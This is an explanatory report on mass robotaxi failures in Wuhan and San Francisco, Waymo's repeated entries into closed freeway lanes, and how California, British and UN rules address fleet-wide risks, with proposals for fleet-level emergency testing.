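Three months later, a similar failure happened in China without a power cut. Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 that Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a video cited by The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, a traffic officer said at least 100 robotaxis had stopped. Police reported no injuries, though videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the robotaxis.

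Some robotaxis stopped on elevated expressways. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* describes a passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose trip should have taken about 20 minutes but took nearly two hours. Customer service didn't answer his calls. After half an hour, a recorded voice in the car mentioned a "network issue". He could have opened the doors, but he stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing close by. The car left the main carriageway only after he finally got a response through its emergency button.

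Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told the same outlet that a communication failure between the cars and Baidu's central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software. A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states this as fact and says the cars were set to stop on the spot if they lost the connection. But The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported in July that neither Baidu nor the authorities had disclosed the cause, and FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported the same in September. By then the cars had returned to a few outer districts of the city. A customer in one district got a ride easily, but another district had hardly any cars.

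If Zhu is right, the cars in Wuhan lost their connection to the support centre, while most of those in San Francisco could reach theirs but it was too busy to help. More assistants would then have helped only in San Francisco. In both cities, the fallback for a car that got no help was often to stay stopped in its lane. 김 (2026), in *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태*, relays the Chinese analysis that such a stop can be the correct response for one car but a danger to the city's traffic when dozens of cars do it together.

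The harm a stopped car does depends heavily on where it is, and when a whole fleet stops at once, some cars will be in dangerous places. A car stopped on a quiet side street blocks little traffic, but on an elevated road with no hard shoulder it is an obstacle in fast traffic, and its passengers cannot safely walk away.

China stopped issuing new robotaxi licences in April and gradually resumed after an industry-wide review ended in late June. A draft national standard would require a self-driving system's onboard software to handle a lost connection or failed remote assistance on its own. This would address both kinds of failure if the software can avoid stopping in the middle of the road.

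### Dead batteries in the Presidio

Waymo's next mass stoppage in San Francisco followed the city's celebrations on 4 July 2026, which drew more than 100,000 people. Many watched the fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge from the Presidio, a large park with few roads out. Afterwards, dozens of Waymos got stuck in the traffic there, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). KQED reports that more than 30 were stuck in the event's only parking area and blocked it for hours.

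*Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes drivers who got out to shout at cars that had not moved for 20 minutes and found nobody inside. Waymos also stood in the middle of junctions packed with pedestrians. Waymo's staff and the fire department took several hours to reach and remove the cars. The Frisc adds that long lines of Waymos blocked shuttles and Muni buses that many people were depending on to get home that night.

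An electric car that stands still keeps using energy for its computers, sensors and air conditioning. At an assumed 3 kilowatts, a car with 6 kilowatt-hours left in its battery would run out in two hours. A human-driven electric car in the same jam could run out too, but Waymo's cars go where the customers are, so many of them converged on the same event at the end of a busy day. Each car that ran out then blocked others that still had some charge, as well as the tow trucks.

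The city's transport agency also failed that night, and apologised for transit breakdowns that included half-mile queues for buses. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Lurie nevertheless attributed much of the disruption to Waymo in his letter to the state. He also wrote that the manual overrides meant to let public safety workers move the cars reportedly "did not work as designed".

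Residents asked for a ban on robotaxis at big events, and the city now uses electronic fences to keep the cars away from some of them. Smith told ABC7 that a ban could work in the short term, but that a hospital technician still has to get to work on those nights. He called the jam an early warning, because next time the cars might trap people or firefighters.

### Whether the changes have worked

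The December fix was for dark traffic signals, and no later blackout in San Francisco appears to have been large enough to test it. The fix could not have helped in the Presidio, where the signals were not the problem. The overrides were supposed to help in any emergency, so their reported failure in July is more worrying than the dead batteries.

Waymo's response to a storm on 18 November 2026 was the clearest sign of progress. It tracked the storm, reduced its fleet beforehand and paused its service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. In the blackout, it had still been taking passengers at 4 p.m., when the lights were already out. Several cars still got stuck on flooded streets during the storm, and Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that they caused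 traffic jams. One blocked the junction of Oak and Cole Streets, and another broke down at Bayshore Boulevard.

That is far better than 1,593 stoppages, but a forecast storm is also easier to prepare for than a fire. A company can send its cars home before the rain starts. It could not do so before an earthquake, which would probably also knock out the lights, the mobile network and some of the roads at once.

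In the power cut, the fireworks and the flood, a single event left many cars stuck and dependent on a limited number of people for help. The same people also deal with smaller stoppages every day. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, estimates that each one takes about 20 minutes to resolve, GSMinfo reports. At that rate, one person on the street could deal with three cars an hour, and the 63 cars of 20 December would have needed 21 hours of work, not counting the time spent driving between them through the gridlock.

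### A test that would have found it

A test with one car would have missed the problem in December. An engineer could have switched off a traffic light, watched the car stop and request help, timed the answer at a few seconds and passed the car. Smaller outages would probably have missed it too. In the queue example, the assistants keep up with 100 or 600 cars and fall behind only above 700, so handling many small outages well is little evidence that a fleet can handle a large one.

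Waymo could have found the problem without putting any cars on the road, by using a simulator to send requests from 800 virtual cars to the real staff at its support centre. The test would have to let stopped cars block one another, as they do in the street, because the first row of the table looks harmless and the danger appears only in the later rows. The useful results would be the longest wait and the number of cars stopped in live lanes, since the average wait could look acceptable even if one car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

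A federal advisory committee had already recommended, in late 2024, that the transport sector prepare for emergencies with scenarios and "break-the-glass" plans. Smith and the legal scholar Matt Wansley had called for planning that covered lost communications, overwhelmed assistants and overwhelmed retrieval crews. Smart Cities Dive quotes a forthcoming law review article that goes further and proposes requiring companies to take part in simulated emergencies.

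A city could add its own dispatchers to such an exercise. If they had called the hotline during a simulated blackout, they would have discovered the long holds before anyone needed an ambulance. Firefighters could have tried the manual override on several cars in a row, some with flat batteries. A second run with the mobile network switched off would test for the failure suspected in Wuhan. A third, with most of the fleet in one park with few exits, would test for the one in the Presidio.

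The company would have to repeat all this as it grew. If Waymo had passed with 600 cars in San Francisco and then expanded to 1,200 with the same 70 assistants, the old result would no longer have applied, even though neither the cars nor their software had changed.

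## What California's rules require of a whole fleet

California does not require a company to repeat its tests when its fleet grows. But the rules the state adopted in April 2026 include several duties that apply to a company's whole fleet. Most concern emergencies, and none limits how long pedestrians have to wait to cross a street.

### Who decides

The California Department of Motor Vehicles' (DMV) *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* allows cars to run in autonomous mode on public roads only as state law and DMV rules permit. The DMV approves the area, the types of road and the hours. A company that carries passengers also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that the April rules did not change the CPUC's separate requirements. CBS News' *California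 DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that the DMV opened nearly all of Southern California to Waymo in November 2025, but the company still needed the CPUC's approval to serve San Diego. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle standards and oversees recalls.

Cities have much less say. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must notify local authorities in writing of the roads it will use, the starting date, the hours and a contact person, but it doesn't need their approval. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) recounts that San Francisco's county transportation authority asked the CPUC in January 2023 to reject Waymo's request to operate commercially throughout the city. The CPUC approved the request that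 August. Hatlestad writes that the board of San Diego's transit agency has voted to oppose Waymo's expansion without local oversight, but the state can ignore the vote.

### Duties that apply to the whole fleet

The DMV can now order a company to cut the size of its fleet. Under the previous rules, from 2018, it could only suspend or revoke the company's permit. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and froze at junctions in August 2023, the DMV did not want to shut the service down, so it worked out a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet with Cruise.

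| Duty | What the company has to do | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| Clear an area | Direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes of an emergency official's message | 1 July 2026 |
| Answer emergency crews | Pick up calls to a dedicated line within 30 seconds, and respond as fast to requests through a car's voice link | 1 July 2026 |
| Free a stuck car | Have remote staff who can immobilise the car, let an official move it, or move it as the official directs | 1 July 2026 |
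| Report stoppages | Send the DMV a report on immobilised cars every quarter | First full quarter after the rules took effect |
| Accept limits | Run fewer cars, use fewer areas or types of road, run shorter hours or put staff aboard, if the DMV orders it | April 2026 |

The two-minute limit applies to sending the order, and the rules set no deadline for the cars to leave. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department changed the wording after commenters objected that its draft went beyond the state law this duty is based on. The cars may also be unable to leave, as they might have been in the December blackout or the Presidio jam, so the order has to come early, while they can still drive.

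This duty took effect on 1 July, three days before the Fourth of July fireworks. But a company has 30 business days to give officials the information they need to start sending messages, so an official who asked that day might have had to wait until mid-August. The law, as published on FindLaw, also requires the length of a closure to be based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency, so a city could not use these messages to keep idle robotaxis off a dead-end street.

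The 30-second limit would rule out holds like the 53-minute one during the December blackout, and a company can meet it with only a few people answering calls. Suppose that 31 calls, the number received that night, arrive at random over six hours and take four minutes each on average. With one person answering, about a third of callers would wait. With two people, 5% would, and with three, fewer than 1%.

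The rules set no time limit for freeing a stuck car after the company answers a call. They don't require the company to fit a manual override, but if it does, the override must let firefighters and police move the car.

### What counts as a stoppage

The DMV used to learn of stalled robotaxis only from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly. The new reports should help, but they count a car as immobilised only if it stops in an active lane, cannot continue, and needs somebody to retrieve it or drive it, at the scene or remotely. They do not count a car that waits ten minutes for a remote assistant's advice and then drives on by itself.

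On 20 December, someone had to retrieve the car manually in at least 63 of the 1,593 stops. If only those stops met the definition, the report would have left out about 96% of the total. It would also leave out two robotaxis that blocked each other for five minutes, as long as they got moving again without human help.

Each time a car is immobilised, the company must report how long the car stood still, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, whether it stopped on rail tracks and whether several of the company's cars were immobilised at the same time. A yes to the last item is a direct sign of a possible correlated failure. The first report should cover July to September 2026, including the night of 4 July.

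The DMV also dropped the disengagement report, which counted how often a test car left autonomous mode. The agency argues that these reports included routine, precautionary interventions and gave little insight into safety. Companies must now report sudden hard braking during testing, but only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, which excludes many of the slower streets where people cross on foot.

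Police notices could fill part of this gap. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees a robotaxi break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. That date comes from the adopted rules, although the California State Assembly gives it as 1 January. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. A notice carries no set penalty, but if officers issued one whenever a robotaxi failed to yield at a crosswalk, California would have an official record of such failures.

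### Growth without a new permit

A company must apply to amend its permit before it makes any of seven changes:

- changing the car's level of automation
- using a new type of road
- raising the maximum speed by more than 15 mph
- entering a new area
- driving in conditions that the permit excludes, such as certain weather
- adding a new make or model
- changing the days or hours of operation

The list does not include adding cars, so Waymo could increase its San Francisco fleet from 1,200 to 6,000 under the same permit, as long as it changed nothing on the list.

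Even when a company needs an amendment, the evidence it must provide is mostly about single cars. It must drive another 25,000 test miles, which a thousand cars could complete by driving 25 miles each. It must also update its safety case, which must cover cybersecurity, the safety of its artificial intelligence and operational safety, among other areas. Operational safety could include the risk of an overloaded support centre, but the deployment rules don't require a test with many cars at once.

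A company must also describe what its cars do if they lose their connection, and how a car with a serious fault will stop safely, away from moving traffic where practicable. These requirements are relevant to failures like the one in Wuhan, but a description that is adequate for one car may not be adequate for a hundred that lose their connection at the same time.

The DMV can therefore limit a fleet's size after something goes wrong, but a company doesn't have to show beforehand that a larger fleet will work. The DMV must normally give 30 days' notice of a restriction, but if it finds an imminent hazard, it can impose one immediately, as it did in November 2026.

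### The same mistake on the freeway

Waymo's cars had been driving into closed freeway lanes since at least April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the events up to June.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Waymos in Phoenix drive past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, once on the 11th and five times on the 19th. |
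| 18 May | Seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricts freeway driving the next day. |
| June | Waymo recalls 3,871 cars, which here means updating their software, and begins to return to freeways on the 25th. |
| 5 November | Three Waymos enter a closed construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame. |
| 6 November | A Waymo tries to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that are holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo reduces its cars' exposure to freeway closures. |
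| 9 November | Three more Waymos drive into coned-off freeway lanes. |
| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo pauses its freeway rides in every market. |
| 19 November | Waymo files another recall for the same kind of problem. |

Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that Waymo's latest recall covers about 4,500 cars and that its cars have entered closed freeway lanes 11 times since 1 October. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these cases.

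Waymo attributes the May entries to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Identical software would explain why seven cars made this mistake on one day. Cars that reach the same cones in similar traffic get similar sensor data and process it the same way, so if one misreads the closure, the next probably will too. Seven human drivers would be less likely to make the same mistake, although badly placed cones can also mislead several people.

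A test of one car at the right arrangement of cones would have revealed this error, so it is not strictly a multi-agent effect. But the fleet makes the error worse by repeating it. A road crew that has just jumped out of the way of one car may have to dodge another a few minutes later.

Once one car has entered a closed lane, the operator could also block that stretch of road for the rest of the fleet within seconds. Kelety and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describe the three entries at Burlingame as a single incident, but Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* says they happened on separate occasions. Unless the cars arrived almost together, a warning from the first could have kept the other two out.

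Every affected car had the June update by the end of that month, but it did not solve the problem. NHTSA is investigating whether a late-2025 update also failed to stop Waymos from passing school buses with flashing red lights. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of those violations came after Waymo said it had installed the fix. Because every car gets the same update, an incomplete fix leaves the same fault across the fleet.

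The DMV's freeway ban on Waymo covers both the company's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), but the cars can still use ordinary streets. Under the 2018 rules, the DMV would have had to choose between suspending a permit altogether and negotiating a voluntary limit. In WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Philip Koopman called the ban firmer than regulators' earlier actions and said it would hurt Waymo mainly on trips to airports.

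The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. The DMV imposed the ban because of a danger that had not yet shown up in that rate, and will lift it once Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the latest recall on 20 November, and the ban appears to have still been in place in early December.

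### What San Francisco and Congress want

After the Presidio jam, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary asking for statewide standards for AVs at major events and in emergencies. ABC7 San Francisco reports that he wants a manual override that works, more transparency before, during and after big events, and proof that the cars can cope with large-scale incidents. Hatlestad quotes his demand as "Prove it before you deploy it." Waymo replied that it had supported some of the city's biggest events and would keep working with city agencies.

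Requiring proof would add the most to the April rules. Those rules already cover communication with emergency crews, but a company could meet every deadline for answering calls while dozens of its cars stood still.

Congressman Kevin Mullin stood with Lurie at a San Francisco fire station on 28 July and proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews, driving through crime scenes and holding up traffic at junctions (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). There is no sign that Congress has passed them. The proposal is mainly about emergencies, though clearer junctions would also help pedestrians.

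### Who can see where the cars stop

Waymo has to report a great deal to the CPUC, but the public can't see much of it. Hatlestad writes that the company blacks out where trips start and end, where its cars stop away from the kerb, how long stoppages last and where the cars charge. She wants the state to publish the stoppage and location data, because without them outsiders can't tell which bike lanes the cars block or how long they delay a bus.

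The case for keeping individual trips confidential is strong. A list of every pick-up would show competitors where the demand is, and a trip from a house to a clinic could identify a patient. Charging locations might interest vandals as well as competitors. Companies had a similar worry about the outside experts who may help the DMV review safety cases, and Covington reports that the DMV promised to include confidentiality terms in the experts' contracts.

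Stoppages are different because they happen in public and affect people who never agreed to take part. Waymo at first treated its December figures as a trade secret, but it is hard to see what competitors gained when the number of stops became public. California could publish the street, hour and duration of every stop over two minutes, and leave out who was aboard and where they were going. The April rules require companies to send immobilisation reports to the DMV, but the deployment rules do not require the DMV to publish them.

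### State, federal and local rules

Companies also have good reasons to want uniform rules. Without them, a company in 15 markets might have to build a different version of its car for each one and report the same stop several times. Covington notes that California's reporting duties overlap with NHTSA's and with other state and local ones. The state also requires a two-way voice link and a light or display that shows when the car is driving itself. Both requirements may intrude on vehicle design, which federal law largely reserves for NHTSA, so a court could strike them down.

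A common format for emergency messages would also be safer than a separate one for each city, because companies and dispatchers could test it together once. But a federal agency cannot know in advance that the Presidio has few exits, or which street an ambulance will need that evening. National rules could set the format and minimum standards, while local officials decide when and where to keep the cars away.

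The rules could change. Covington reports that the Teamsters, a union that represents many drivers, have promised to challenge them in court, and that leading state and federal politicians want to overturn them.

### Britain and the United Nations

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which covers Great Britain, comes closer to addressing the overall effect of self-driving cars. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer with these vehicles than they would be without them. The second aim could cover crashes caused by extra traffic, or collisions between human drivers behind a stopped robotaxi. The Act also requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform in general.

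However, the Act doesn't require a company to test many copies of its software together. It also has no measure of pedestrian access, so a street that people are too frightened to cross could count as safe. British local authorities have more power than Californian ones, because a driverless service that resembles a taxi needs the local licensing authority's consent.

The draft United Nations regulation on automated driving, which government experts agreed in January 2026, applies to types of vehicle. It requires manufacturers to provide a safety management system, a safety case, tests on tracks and roads, and reports on how the vehicles perform in use. Those reports could reveal a fault that many cars share, but only after the cars are on the road. The draft does not appear to require a test with many cars or evidence of how long pedestrians wait to cross.

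### What a fleet-level test could consist of

Hammond and colleagues recommend simulating many AI systems interacting and studying how well the results match reality. A robotaxi company could simulate one copy of its software for each car it plans to own, along with the streets and the support centre. But a simulation can miss whatever its designers leave out, such as an unusual row of cones or pedestrians who change their habits over two years.

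The law review article quoted by Smart Cities Dive proposes making rehearsed outages compulsory, which would test the real staff and equipment. California could build on the duties already in force by having the DMV and a fire department send an emergency message without warning and measure how long the cars take to leave. If the company knew the date, it could bring in extra staff to pass. Rehearsals also cannot reveal failures that nobody thought to rehearse or that develop slowly.

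San Francisco's transport agencies argued in 2023 for a series of limited expansions instead of unlimited permission. Each stage could have a rule that stops further growth if, for example, long stoppages per thousand rides rise above a set level or a car delays an ambulance. A fleet of 600 cars that grew by a quarter at each stage would reach 750, then about 940, then about 1,170. In the earlier example of a blackout with 70 remote assistants, the backlog would first appear at 750 cars, when 50 would be stuck, instead of at 1,200 cars, when 500 would be stuck.

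That works only if a blackout, or a rehearsal of one, happens during the stage. If large blackouts come once every two years on average, nearly nine out of ten three-month stages would pass without one. The company would therefore have to repeat the rehearsal at each stage.

Slower growth could also mean more crashes with injuries. Each Waymo drives roughly 12,500 miles in three months, so holding back 400 cars for that long means about 5 million fewer miles. At the injury rates in Waymo's comparison with human drivers, those miles would prevent about 12 crashes with injuries if each replaced a mile of human driving. If nearly half of the miles were empty, as in the summer of 2026, the number would be closer to five. Preventing a failure that kept ambulances from patients could justify a delay of a few months, but an indefinite freeze would be much harder to justify.

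Published measures would let outsiders check how the fleet performs between tests. Hatlestad and Lurie both want more data from the companies, but nobody appears to have asked the state to publish how long pedestrians wait to cross. A city could measure these waits itself and publish them with the number and length of robotaxi stoppages. It would also need the same measurements from streets with few robotaxis, because waits can grow for other reasons, such as more private cars or a change in the signals. These figures can't show how the fleet would behave in a blackout or at five times its size.
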